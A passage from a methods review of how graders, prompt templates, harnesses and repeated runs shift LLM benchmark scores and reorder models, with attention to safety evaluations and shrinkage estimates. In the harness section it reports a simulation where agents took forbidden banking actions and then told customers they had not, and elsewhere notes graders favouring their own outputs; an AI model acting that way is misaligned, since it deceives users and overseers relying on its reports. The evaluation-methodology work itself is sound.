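| Full crossing | P, Q, R | P, Q, R | P, Q, R | P, Q, R | 900 |
| Rotation | P | Q | R | P | 300 |
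| Separate randomisation for each item | R | P | P | Q | 300 |
| Standard protocol | P | P | P | P | 300 |

The same layouts work for templates, but crossing them takes more computation because the model has to write a new response for each one. Crossing three templates with three graders would take 900 responses and 2,700 gradings per model. For batches, the evaluator can run all the models on the same days and through the same provider.

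All four designs remove the graders' main effects from the difference between two models, because the same graders score every model on the same items. They differ in how much of the model-by-grader interaction they leave in that difference. A standard protocol leaves one grader's interaction at full size. Crossing and rotation leave the panel's average interaction, which is smaller but not zero. Separate randomisation does nearly the same but adds a small error, because some graders get more items than others by chance.

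The earlier invented benchmark, with 400 items and a model-by-grader standard deviation of 2 points, shows how much this helps. The last column applies to claims about graders in general and again ignores smaller terms.

| Design | Gradings per model | Smallest detectable difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard protocol, one grader | 400 | 6.9 |
| Rotation over two graders | 400 | 5.7 |
| Rotation over four graders | 400 | 5.0 |
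| Random assignment of four graders | 400 | 5.0 |
| Full crossing of four graders | 1,600 | 5.0 |

Rotation over two graders is enough to detect, without extra gradings, the six-point gap that a single grader could not establish. Full crossing does better only on sources of error that the table leaves out, such as random noise in each grading, which it averages over four graders.

*SEAM* (2024), a benchmark of multi-document tasks, notes that popular benchmarks typically test every model with a single prompt template per task. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that rephrasing the template can drastically change models' relative performance. Using the same template for every model therefore treats them equally, but may still favour some of them.

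### Rotating the graders

CyclicJudge is a rotation scheme for a fixed panel. The evaluator shuffles the items and assigns graders to them in a repeating order. If the panel has five graders and each item gets seven gradings, the first two graders grade the first item twice, and the next item starts with the third grader. Over the whole benchmark, each grader does the same number of gradings, give or take one. The shuffle matters because some benchmarks list their topics in a repeating order, so without it one grader could get all the items on a topic.

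Zhu and colleagues compare rotation with two other ways to spend the same number of gradings. Let $n$ be the number of items, $B$ the gradings per item and $K$ the size of the panel. Let $\sigma_\beta^2$ be the variance between repeated responses to an item, $\sigma_\gamma^2$ the variance of the graders' offsets from the panel average, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the remaining noise. Leaving out the differences between items, which are the same for all three methods, the variance of a model's score is:

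| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| All $K$ graders mark each response | $(K\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/nB$ |
| One random grader marks each response | $(\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/nB$ |
| The graders rotate | $(\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/nB$ |

For the same amount of grading, having every grader score every response covers fewer responses, so it averages out less of the variation between them. Random assignment covers more responses, but by chance it uses some graders more than others. Rotating the graders also covers more responses, and it uses the graders evenly.

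Zhu and colleagues tested this with five models that also served as the five graders. With one response per item and one grader, the grader's offset accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a model's MT-Bench score, and for a similar or larger share on MindEval. In individual grades for GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, the variance between items (0.634) was larger than the variance between graders (0.339). But averaging over 80 items reduces the item variance to 0.008, while the grader variance stays at 0.339 if there is only one grader. At five gradings per item, rotation had a variance about 27% to 40% lower than random assignment on MT-Bench.

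These offsets could change the ranking because they differed between models, whereas an offset common to all models would not. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader, Gemini 3 Flash led Qwen 2.5 7B by 2.7 points on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, but with Qwen as the grader, the two tied. Three different models came first across the five graders. The next table shows how often each method's top model differed from the full panel's, at five gradings per item on MT-Bench.

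| Method | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One grader for the whole benchmark | 51% |
| One random grader for each response | 33% |
| All five graders for each response | 27% |
| Rotation | 20% |

The panel's top two models had average scores of 8.75 and 8.72, so even a small error could swap them. At 50 gradings per item, rotation ranked a different model first only 0.2% of the time, but the single grader still did so about half the time. On MindEval, the single grader ranked a different model first in 20% of cases, while all three multi-grader methods always matched the panel's top choice. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using several graders, and rotation adds to it when the top models' scores are close.

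The comparison counts gradings but not responses. With five gradings per item, rotation requires five responses from the model, whereas having every grader mark the same response requires only one. On an agent benchmark where attempts are expensive to run and cheap to grade, it would make more sense to have every grader mark each attempt.

The results also depend on the assumption that the panel's average is correct, so any bias in that average remains. On MindEval, Claude scored its own responses 0.41 points above the panel average and every other model's responses at least half a point below it. After rotation, Claude's score still includes a fifth of any such favouritism. Excluding each model from grading its own responses would remove the favouritism, but different panels would then grade the models, and the graders' main effects would no longer cancel.

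### Randomising conditions for each item

In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) randomise the template by drawing the worked examples, task description, prompt format and answer labels at random for each item. They repeat the whole benchmark several times with new draws and report the average score.

Their argument concerns the variance of a score on $m$ items. If $y_k$ is the result on item $k$, then

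$$\text{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{m^2}\left[\sum_k \text{Var}(y_k) + 2\sum_{k<l}\text{Cov}(y_k, y_l)\right]$$

When every item uses the same template, a template that suits the model raises many results together, so the covariances between items are positive. Drawing a template separately for each item makes the template effects more nearly independent and reduces the covariances. For example, suppose templates shift a model's score relative to other models with a standard deviation of two points. Using one random template for the whole benchmark leaves an error of that size. With a separate draw for each of 400 items, the error relative to the average template falls to about 0.1 points.

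On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending to a short passage, randomisation lowered the reported correlation between items from 0.457 to 0.119. The drop fits the argument, but the values are hard to interpret. If 100 such items had an average correlation of 0.457, the score would have a standard deviation of about 30 points, far more than the few points Li and colleagues observed between runs.

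The paper's main claim is that the new method needs about three runs to bring the standard deviation of the average score down to two points, compared with about 6.5 for the usual approach. The usual approach varied only one feature of the template between runs, while the new method varied several and drew them separately for each item. A version that varied several features but kept them the same for all items within a run needed a number of runs between the two, so both changes contributed to the reduction.

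Li and colleagues also estimated the probability that random variation would reverse the order of two models. Randomising all the features lowered this probability by 12% to 32% on four benchmarks, across a range of possible true gaps between the models. The ranking test used four older models, and all the benchmarks had answer keys, so it is not yet known how well the method works for safety items and language-model graders.

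An evaluator also needs a pool of valid templates. *State of What Art?* used a language model to write thousands of paraphrases of task instructions, and human checkers accepted 90% of those for one benchmark and 84% for another. Using the rejected paraphrases would have changed the task. In safety testing, the results for the worst templates are still worth reporting, because the average can hide them.

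### Improving the standard protocol

Some standard protocols separate models better than others, and the comparison between Anand's general rubric and MT-Bench's own grading instructions shows how much this can matter. MT-Bench's instructions include reference answers written by GPT-4 for mathematics, reasoning and coding. One grader often returned nothing when given these longer prompts, so Anand compared the protocols on the 38 systems and 33 items with complete data from the other eight graders.

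With the native protocol, differences between systems made up 8.4% of the variance in scores, up from 4.8%. The number of graders needed for a generalizability coefficient of 0.8 with 30 items fell from 18 to 3. The native protocol requires no more calls, so an evaluator should probably improve the grading instructions before enlarging the panel. But Anand changed the template, scale and reference answers together, so the result doesn't show which change helped.

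The smallest detectable difference improved much less, from 0.61 to 0.56 points on the same scale. The systems scored further apart under the native protocol, which accounts for most of the reduction in graders needed. A single grader still fell just short of 0.8, but the evaluator could reach a target of 0.75 with either two graders on 30 items or one grader on 77.

### Pairwise comparison and position bias

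Another protocol change is to ask graders which of two responses is better. In Anand's test, four graders compared 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items. They judged each pair of responses in both orders, then repeated every judgment once. The graders largely agreed about which systems were better, which is why the single-grader ceiling reported earlier was 0.986.

The drawback was position bias, which gave the response shown first an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points. This advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. Showing every tested system's response first would therefore not make the ranking fair, because some systems would gain more than others.

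Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results removes the order bias but doubles the number of gradings. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also recommends checking both orders, and suggests calling a tie or asking a person if the verdict flips. Counting a tie as half a win gives the same score as averaging. An evaluator who can't run both orders can choose one at random for each item, which removes the bias on average but leaves some noise.

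Position is unusually easy to balance because it has only two levels. Once an evaluator has used both, there are no other positions to generalise to, and averaging over the two orders removes any interaction between system and position. A panel of graders or a pool of templates, however, omits most of the possible ones.

Pairwise grading still requires many items. With one grader and both orders, Anand's smallest detectable difference was 19.1 percentage points on 30 items and 10.1 on 500. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points.

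Agreement among graders also doesn't show that they are right. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) checked language-model verdicts on papers against human scores. Pairwise comparison looked better than absolute rating only until the evaluation adjusted each method to its own base rate. The difference had come from where the ratings fell on the scale, not from how they ranked the papers. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that a pairwise verdict can't record that both responses are bad. This is a further problem for safety work, because a model can win most of its comparisons and still be unsafe.

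### Where design and modelling need each other

An evaluator can't redesign an evaluation that is already over. In MT-Bench's published comparisons, one Claude model appeared second far more often than first, and the reverse was true of a Llama model. Katoch and colleagues fitted a statistical model with terms for position, response length and a grader's preference for its own family. About one pair of models in ten changed order after the correction (the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.80). A correction like this may be the only option unless the evaluator can regrade the stored responses or has anchor models to link the results.

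But a statistical model can't recover everything that a better design would have shown. Suppose a grader prefers longer responses, and the longer responses also win more often. They may be better, or the grader may simply like length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, write the log-odds that response $a$ beats response $b$ as

$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c(x_a - x_b) + \kappa$$

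where $\theta$ is quality, $x$ is a feature such as length, $c$ is the grader's preference for that feature and $\kappa$ is the advantage of coming first. Adding any number $\delta$ to $c$ and subtracting $\delta x$ from each response's quality leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. The data therefore can't separate quality from the preference for length, and any estimate that does so gets the split from its prior. In tests on 48 sets of real judgments, even 26 times as many comparisons added no information about it.

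The position effect does not have this problem, because the evaluator can show the grader the same two responses in both orders. Xu and colleagues propose a similar design for length, in which the grader sees a short and a long version of the same content. Only length changes, not quality, so the data can identify the grader's length preference. Favouritism also has this problem. If GPT-4 is the only grader, comparisons alone cannot show whether it favours OpenAI's models or those models are better, so Katoch and colleagues' estimate of own-family preference depends on their assumptions.

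Supporters of modelling reply that a balanced design still needs the right error term. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three language models each accept or reject 30 research proposals in a single prompt, and repeated this in 200 sessions with the proposals in random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection but 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, and all three graders were stricter in some sessions than in others. Each grader's 6,000 verdicts are therefore not independent, and the analyst should calculate confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap over sessions.

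In one analysis, random order and simple averaging were enough to find the best item if its lead was large enough. A Williams square puts each item in every position, and after every other item, equally often. In simulations with six items, it raised the chance of picking the best by 1 to 3 percentage points for one grader and not at all for another.

Simple averaging was less reliable for comparing groups of items. Li and Ding simulated two groups with the same average quality on the log-odds scale but different spreads. Tests based on simple averages found a false difference 18% of the time with 30 sessions and 55% of the time with 150, while the false-positive rate of a mixed model's standard test stayed close to the intended 5%. Whether this is an error depends on the estimand. Suppose one model has a 12% chance of an unsafe response on every item, and another has a 2% chance on half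 the items and a 50% chance on the rest. Their average log-odds are about equal, but the second model gives unsafe responses 26% of the time. For a safety ranking based on the share of unsafe responses, that difference is real and the simple average measures it correctly.

For a claim about graders in general, the error term must also include the variance of the model-by-grader interaction averaged over the panel. Rotation reduces that variance but makes it harder to estimate. In the invented benchmark with four rotating graders, each grader marks only 100 items. The gap between two models under one grader therefore has a standard error of about 4.2 points from the items alone, while the true gaps vary between graders by only about 2.8 points. To get a usable error term while keeping the number of gradings low, an evaluator can rotate the graders over most items and have all of them mark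 a smaller random subset, which is used to estimate the variance components for a D-study.

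## How far conditions move safety scores and reorder models

For a ranking, the choice between fixed and random effects matters only if model-by-condition interactions are large. If the margins between models were the same under every grader and harness, both methods would give the same order with almost the same uncertainty. Much of the published evidence instead measures how far a condition moves every model's score. Such shifts matter for a safety threshold, but they cancel out of a ranking when every model is tested under every condition.

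### Graders

In Messing's AILuminate analysis, three language models graded 141 mostly safe responses from Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. The results show how much a safety score can depend on the grader. The table compares them with his results for MMLU, where he scored three models against an answer key. Each figure is a share of the variance of the average score.

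| Source of variance | AILuminate (safety) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | 43.8% | no grader |
| Items within a category | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Grader by item | 16.7% | no grader |
| Grader by template | 12.4% | no grader |
| Template | under 0.5% | 2.7%, including its interactions |
| Tested models | not separated | 6.7% |
| Tested model by item | not separated | 10.5% |

The AILuminate figures describe score levels. Both the 43.8% and the 12.4% would cancel from a crossed ranking, the 12.4% because a grader that is harsher under one set of instructions is harsher on every model. Any disagreement about which model is safest is part of the 16.7%. Official AILuminate scores no longer come from a panel, so the 43.8% does not describe error in them. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for this work.

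Newer graders also differ in strictness. To choose a grader for its safety-testing platform, *MUSE* (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 mark the same 190 responses. GPT-4o counted 12.1% of them as compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 counted 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about compliance, GPT-4o counted the response as compliance and GPT-5.2 did not. The responses came from six models, but the results are not broken down by model, so they don't show whether the choice of grader affects the models' order.

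*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored 79 models on 493 attacks, once with a keyword rule and once with GPT-4o-mini. The two graders gave different attack success rates but ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Still, a correlation of 0.87 typically means that about one pair of models in six switched order. Outside safety, *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) replaced its grader and found that the gap between one pair of models barely changed, while another pair switched order.

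A refusal study allows a rough estimate of the interaction itself. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each. Two graders, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, marked all the responses from two of the models. The table shows how many responses each grader counted as refusals. Larsen does not report the 90.7% figure, but it can be calculated from the published totals.

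| Grader | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.1% | 90.7% | 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.3% | 81.3% | 2.0 |

Claude graded both models more strictly than the other grader did, and the difference was much larger for Qwen. The models stayed in the same order, but the gap between them shrank by 5.6 points. This change corresponds to a model-by-grader standard deviation of about 2.8 points, slightly above the two points in the invented benchmark used earlier. With only two models and two graders, the estimate is extremely imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 1 to about 90 points.

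Such interactions arise partly because graders react differently to a model's style. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 graders on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related requests. It varied five features unrelated to safety: an opening apology, a fake source, a closing offer of help, wordier phrasing and the order of the responses. In one test, graders compared a response with a copy that differed only in opening with an apology. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with the apology almost every time (a net win rate of 97%).

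In their second test, which is closer to a ranking, they added the apology to every response from one of two models and measured how much that model's win rate changed. Across the 11 graders, the average change was about 6 points, with a standard deviation of about 7. The win rate rose 15 points when GPT-4 Turbo was the grader and fell 8 points when Command R was. The average change is a bias that graders share, and the differences around it are a model-by-grader interaction.

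Real models differ less than this, since no model apologises in every response while its rival never does. If one model opened with an apology in a fifth more of its responses, the expected shift would be roughly a fifth as large. Changing the order of the responses moved win rates by up to 29 points, but an evaluator can remove that effect by running both orders. Wordier phrasing and offers of help moved them by at most two points. The graders all date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current graders. Panels of graders were still sensitive to these features, though less so than single graders. A grader's agreement with human raters was a poor predictor of how sensitive it was.

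In some safety tests, a language model also writes the requests. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) studied an audit in Norwegian in which one model, the auditor, plays the user over several turns, the tested model replies, and a grader scores the conversation. The study varied all three roles. The tested models accounted for the largest share of variance (a partial $\eta^2$ of 0.52), followed by the auditors (0.28) and the graders (0.25). These are partial shares, so they do not add up to one. The tested models' share is also inflated because half of those models were versions whose refusals had been deliberately removed.

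Gautam and colleagues argue that most of the grader share cancels when an evaluator compares models, because the more capable graders usually disagreed by only one step on a five-step scale and rarely disagreed about whether a failure was critical. This is plausible, but they did not estimate the interaction between grader and model. Auditor differences do not cancel this way. The strongest auditor pushed the scores of all the safety-trained models so low that the gaps between them collapsed, so an auditor that is very good at finding failures can be a bad choice for ranking models.

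### Templates, sampling settings and scoring rules

In the AILuminate analysis, the wording of the graders' instruction template explained less than 0.5% of the variance on its own. The tested models had already written their responses, so the analysis did not measure how the four models would react to reworded requests.

The MMLU analysis did vary the wording given to the tested models, and the effect was again small. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four templates. Messing reasonably excluded a fifth template, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, because his method requires templates to keep the same answer format. Many responses to that template ran on until the software cut them off, and marking them wrong would have raised the share due to templates from 2.7% to 70%. A variance component for templates therefore depends heavily on which templates the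 analyst accepts.

For a ranking, the interaction between tested models and items is the more important MMLU figure. At 10.5%, it is larger than the 6.7% for differences between the models themselves. Messing's formula divides both by the number of models, so the comparison also holds for a single model's standing. With 200 questions, the random choice of questions would move a model relative to the others by at least as much as these three models typically differed. An evaluator who wants the order to hold for other questions has to account for this, unlike one who treats the questions as fixed.

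Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, looked directly at order. They ran Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B on five benchmarks related to alignment and varied four choices that evaluators make:

- the template (a bare question, a role to play, detailed instructions or a request to reason step by step);
- the sampling setting (temperature 0, 0.3 or 0.7);
- the number of worked examples (none, three or five);
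- the scoring rule.

One scoring rule uses the answer the model writes, and the other, log-probability scoring, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. The valid combinations gave 48 configurations on each of four benchmarks and 12 on the fifth, for a total of 612 cells across the three models.

On every benchmark, at least one pair of models changed order between configurations. For the pair that changed order most often on each benchmark, the table shows the share of configurations that reversed the pair's more common order, which can be at most 50%.

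| Benchmark | What it tests | All configurations | Written answers only | Orders reached, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | repeating common falsehoods | 47.9% | 36.1% | 5 |
| BBQ | social bias | 43.8% | 25.0% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | recognising implicit hate | 35.4% | 36.1% | 5 |
| XSTest | refusing harmless requests | 29.2% | 36.1% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 25.0% | not available | 3 |

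On the first four benchmarks, the average rank correlation between two configurations was between 0.05 and 0.16, where unrelated orders would give zero. Knowing the order of the models under one configuration therefore told you very little about their order under another. On CrowS-Pairs, the average correlation was higher, at 0.63.

The models changed order partly because their scores were close. On BBQ, their average scores across configurations were 66.1%, 68.1% and 69.4%, and Li and colleagues count a reversal even if the leader is a single item ahead. Closeness doesn't fully explain the reversals, though, because the averages on XSTest ran from 76.1% to 85.1% and the configurations still produced all six possible orders (five if the highest temperature is excluded).

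Some configurations may also have been poor tests. All three models have the same lowest score, 50.5%, on both ToxiGen and XSTest, which could happen if a configuration led each model to give the same answer to nearly every item. Removing configurations with more than 5% unreadable answers hardly changed the results, but that check would not catch a readable answer that never varies.

The scoring rule mattered especially on TruthfulQA. The models kept the same order in all 12 configurations that used log-probability scoring. Their order reversed only between configurations that scored written answers, or between configurations that used different scoring rules. Choosing the most likely answer from a list is a different task from writing a truthful one, so evaluators should probably treat the scoring rule as part of the test's definition rather than as a random draw.

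Li and colleagues also split the variance in scores from written answers. Differences between the three models accounted for 1.8% (ToxiGen) to 25.4% (TruthfulQA) of it, and interactions accounted for 41% to 54%. The interaction figure is an upper limit on the share that can reorder the models, because it includes effects that all the models share, such as template by sampling setting. In a separate check, they ran Qwen through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores spanned 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, partly because the packages score different things. Because this check used only one model, it can't show whether the choice of package reorders models.

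The grid is narrow, as its authors acknowledge. It covers three small open models from 2024, compressed to run on consumer hardware, with one fixed set of items per benchmark and no jailbreaks or long conversations. The 47.9% shows that an evaluator who wanted a particular order could often get it without using an unusual setting. It is not the probability that another evaluator would find the opposite order, because the configurations were chosen by hand from common practice.

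### Repeated runs

To measure the effect of chance, the main part of Larsen's study sent each of the 876 requests to each model at four temperatures with five random seeds (the numbers that start the sampling process). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. The range was 5% to 12% when comparing only responses at temperature 0, and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of this variation came from the grader, which gave inconsistent labels in 5.8% of cases where Qwen 2.5 produced five identical responses to a request.

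These percentages describe individual requests, and much of the variation averages out when a model is scored on all 876. At temperature 1, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label for its request 90.3% of the time. Even if every mismatch changed whether the response counted as a refusal, the standard error of the model's refusal rate from one run would be only about one percentage point. The four models refused 78.5%, 79.3%, 81.3% and 92.5% of the time, so a single run would reliably put Qwen 3 first but could easily swap Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 at the bottom.

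Chance matters more on small tests. In the eight-scenario Norwegian audit, a safety-trained model's score from one run typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. After nine runs, the difference was 0.9 points.

Repeated runs allow models to be ranked by average refusal rate or by the share of requests that succeed at least once, and the two orders may differ. Someone worried about users who keep retrying might care about the second measure. Of Larsen's four models, Gemma had the lowest refusal rate but also the fewest requests whose labels changed. All four models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the flip rates apply to larger ones.

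### Harnesses

The clearest evidence about rankings comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, though it tests command-line work, not safety. The published intervals separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, and Messing's intervals separate none. He analysed 22,198 trials of 17 models in six harnesses, using only runs with matching settings to estimate the model-by-harness standard deviation of 3.5 points. His intervals also treat the tasks as random, so the harness isn't the only reason the four separations disappear. Testing every model in all six harnesses would cut the interaction's contribution to the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models' scores from nearly ten points to about four.

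Other comparisons suggest larger effects, and some show why changes in scores should be separated from changes in rank. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results for the same models in two harnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22 points. A third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points, and only the extra loss of about 14 points is an interaction between model and harness.

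Changing the harness can also reverse the order of current models. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which used 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude beat GPT in one harness and lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points. The gap between the two models therefore moved by more than 30 points. If the interaction had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the gap would typically change by about seven points from one harness to another, which suggests that the interaction was much larger on those tasks. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows, found that GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 consistently did better in Claude Code than in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did better in Codex.

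Some score gaps between harnesses are not lasting properties of the model and harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a case in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. It also notes that earlier comparisons had not checked whether swapping the harness moved a score more than rerunning the same harness did. Its own tests, which included reruns, found real effects for particular pairings of model and harness, but the direction of the effect varied by model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that the gaps between harnesses on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard are well above most of the published standard errors. But developers chose which harnesses to submit, so those gaps may partly reflect each team's effort.

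There is less evidence on safety scores. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) tested whether agents in a simulated bank followed conduct rules, such as the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan. Four recent open models each handled 156 cases in five harnesses. A program scored their actions, so there was no grader. The table shows the percentage of cases each model handled correctly.

| Model | Fixed pipeline | Tool loop | Rules found by search | Long customer history | Reviewer |
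|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |
| Average | 90.5 | 88.8 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 92.1 |

The four models' averages differ by less than five points, but Qwen came first with a reviewer (a second copy of the model that checks each action) and last when it had to search for the rules. The evidence for an interaction, meaning that the harness affects some models differently from others, is suggestive (p = 0.07), and the intervals of neighbouring models overlap. The scores for each combination of model and harness deviate by about 2.5 points from what the model and harness averages predict. Chance probably accounts for more than half of that variance, which would leave an interaction of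 roughly 1.5 points, about the same as the typical difference between the four models.

Huyut also describes a study by Gringras in which the main effect of the harness explained only 0.5% of the variance in safety scores across six models. The study also found large interactions between the harness and particular models, so a safety ranking could still change under a different harness.

Safety scores can also depend on what evidence the evaluator collects. In 26% of the violations in Huyut's simulation, the agent took a forbidden action and then told the customer it had not. A grader that read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. This result comes from an exploratory analysis with two language-model graders and a human check.

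### Close and distant models

Suppose two models differ by $D$ points on average across all acceptable conditions, and the model-by-condition interaction has standard deviation $\sigma$. If the interactions are normal and independent, the probability that one randomly chosen condition reverses their order is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{-D}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to the estimates above and to a larger value, and ignores noise from items and repeated runs.

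| Interaction standard deviation, in points | 1 point apart | 5 points apart | 10 points apart | 20 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (bank rules, harnesses) | 32% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2.8 (refusals, graders) | 40% | 10% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 3.5 (Terminal-Bench, harnesses) | 42% | 16% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 10 (illustration) | 47% | 36% | 24% | 8% |

When models are one point apart, an evaluator can report which scored higher with a particular grader or harness, but even with the smallest interaction in the table, she has little reason to expect the same order under other conditions. When models are 20 points apart, fixed and random effects lead to the same ranking unless the interaction is far larger than the first three estimates. *When Agents Fail* (2026) fits this pattern. Across four models and four harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the best harness depended on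 the model, and switching harnesses moved one model by 18 points, but DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview was still the strongest overall and Qwen the weakest.

Leading models often have similar scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that the top six models on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, were within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness. With an interaction of 3.5 points, even two models whose true averages differed by 4.9 points would change places in about one harness in six.

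Safety scores can be even closer together, because most responses are safe. Four models with unsafe shares of 4%, 5%, 7% and 8%, for example, span only four points. A model-by-grader standard deviation of two points would reverse the order of the first and last models 8% of the time, and of the first two 36% of the time. This interaction may well be smaller when unsafe responses are rare, since graders have fewer responses to disagree about, but none of these studies measured it on a benchmark where nearly every response is safe.

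## What shrinkage does to a ranking

When the leading models are only a few points apart, part of each gap is noise. Partial pooling reduces noise by pulling estimates towards a group mean. Analysts apply it to the effects of conditions and to the models' scores, but only pooling the scores affects the ranking directly.

### Shrinking conditions and shrinking models

Shrinking condition effects changes how an analyst adjusts the scores. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) corrects a language-model grader's scores separately for each rubric. Five calibration examples are too few to fit a correction line for one rubric, so the method pulls each rubric's intercept and slope towards the average across rubrics. If a rubric's estimated slope is still below about 0.3 after shrinkage, the paper advises against correcting its scores, because the grader's scores then have practically no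 correlation with people's. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) applies shrinkage to subgroups of a benchmark. Its shrunken estimates of a model's performance were consistently more precise than direct averages for small subgroups and agreed with them for large ones. A safety evaluator could use the same method for hazard categories with only a few requests each.

Neither kind of adjustment necessarily changes the order of the models. In a crossed design, a grader's overall strictness cancels out of comparisons between models, no matter how much the analyst shrinks it. The size of that adjustment affects the order only if different graders marked different models, a problem the next section covers.

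Shrinking the AI models' own scores means treating those models as draws from a population too. A hierarchical model often shrinks both the grader effects and the AI models' scores in one fit. If an AI model then changes position, a reader can't tell from the final ranking whether an adjustment for conditions or the shrinkage of its own score moved it.

### The weight on a model's own score

Let a model's true unsafe share be $\theta$, drawn from a normal population of models with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$. The benchmark produces a score $y$ with standard error $s$. Before the test, the best guess for $\theta$ is $\mu$, with variance $\tau^2$. The score is a second estimate, with variance $s^2$. The best combination weights each by the inverse of its variance:

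$$\hat\theta = \frac{\mu/\tau^2 + y/s^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/s^2} = \mu + w\,(y-\mu), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

The weight $w$ is the fraction of a model's distance from the mean that remains after shrinkage. It equals the between-model variance divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. If the standard error equals the between-model standard deviation, $w$ is 1/2 and the estimate is halfway between the score and the mean.

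If $s^2$ is the relative error variance from a D-study, $w$ equals the generalizability coefficient. Anand's single-grader ceiling of 0.600 on MT-Bench is therefore also a ceiling on $w$. Someone who has only one grader but wants a ranking for graders in general should keep 60% of each gap between systems, even with unlimited items.

The choice between fixed and random effects affects shrinkage through $s$. In the invented benchmark from earlier, with 400 items and one grader, the error variance was 2.25 with the grader fixed and 6.25 with the grader random. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of two points, the weights are 0.64 and 0.39 respectively, so treating the grader as random brings the models' estimates closer together.

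It doesn't reorder them. With the same standard error and the same group mean, two models have the same weight, and

$$\hat\theta_1 - \hat\theta_2 = w\,(y_1-y_2)$$

Since $w$ is positive, the model with the lower score also has the lower estimate. A crossed benchmark comes close to this case, although the standard error of a pass/fail score depends on the score and is smaller near 0% and 100%. The order still doesn't change if every model has the same number of independent gradings and the same prior, because more unsafe responses then always mean a higher estimate.

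### When the order changes

Shrinkage can change the order of models when some are measured more precisely than others. In the following invented example, the population of models has a mean unsafe share of 10% and a standard deviation of two percentage points.

| Model | Unsafe share | Standard error, in points | Weight | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 3 | 0.31 | 8.8% |
| B | 7% | 1 | 0.80 | 7.6% |
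| C | 20% | 3 | 0.31 | 13.1% |

Model A has the lowest unsafe share, but B has the lowest estimate after shrinkage. A's result comes from a smaller test, so more of its distance from the mean is likely to be luck.

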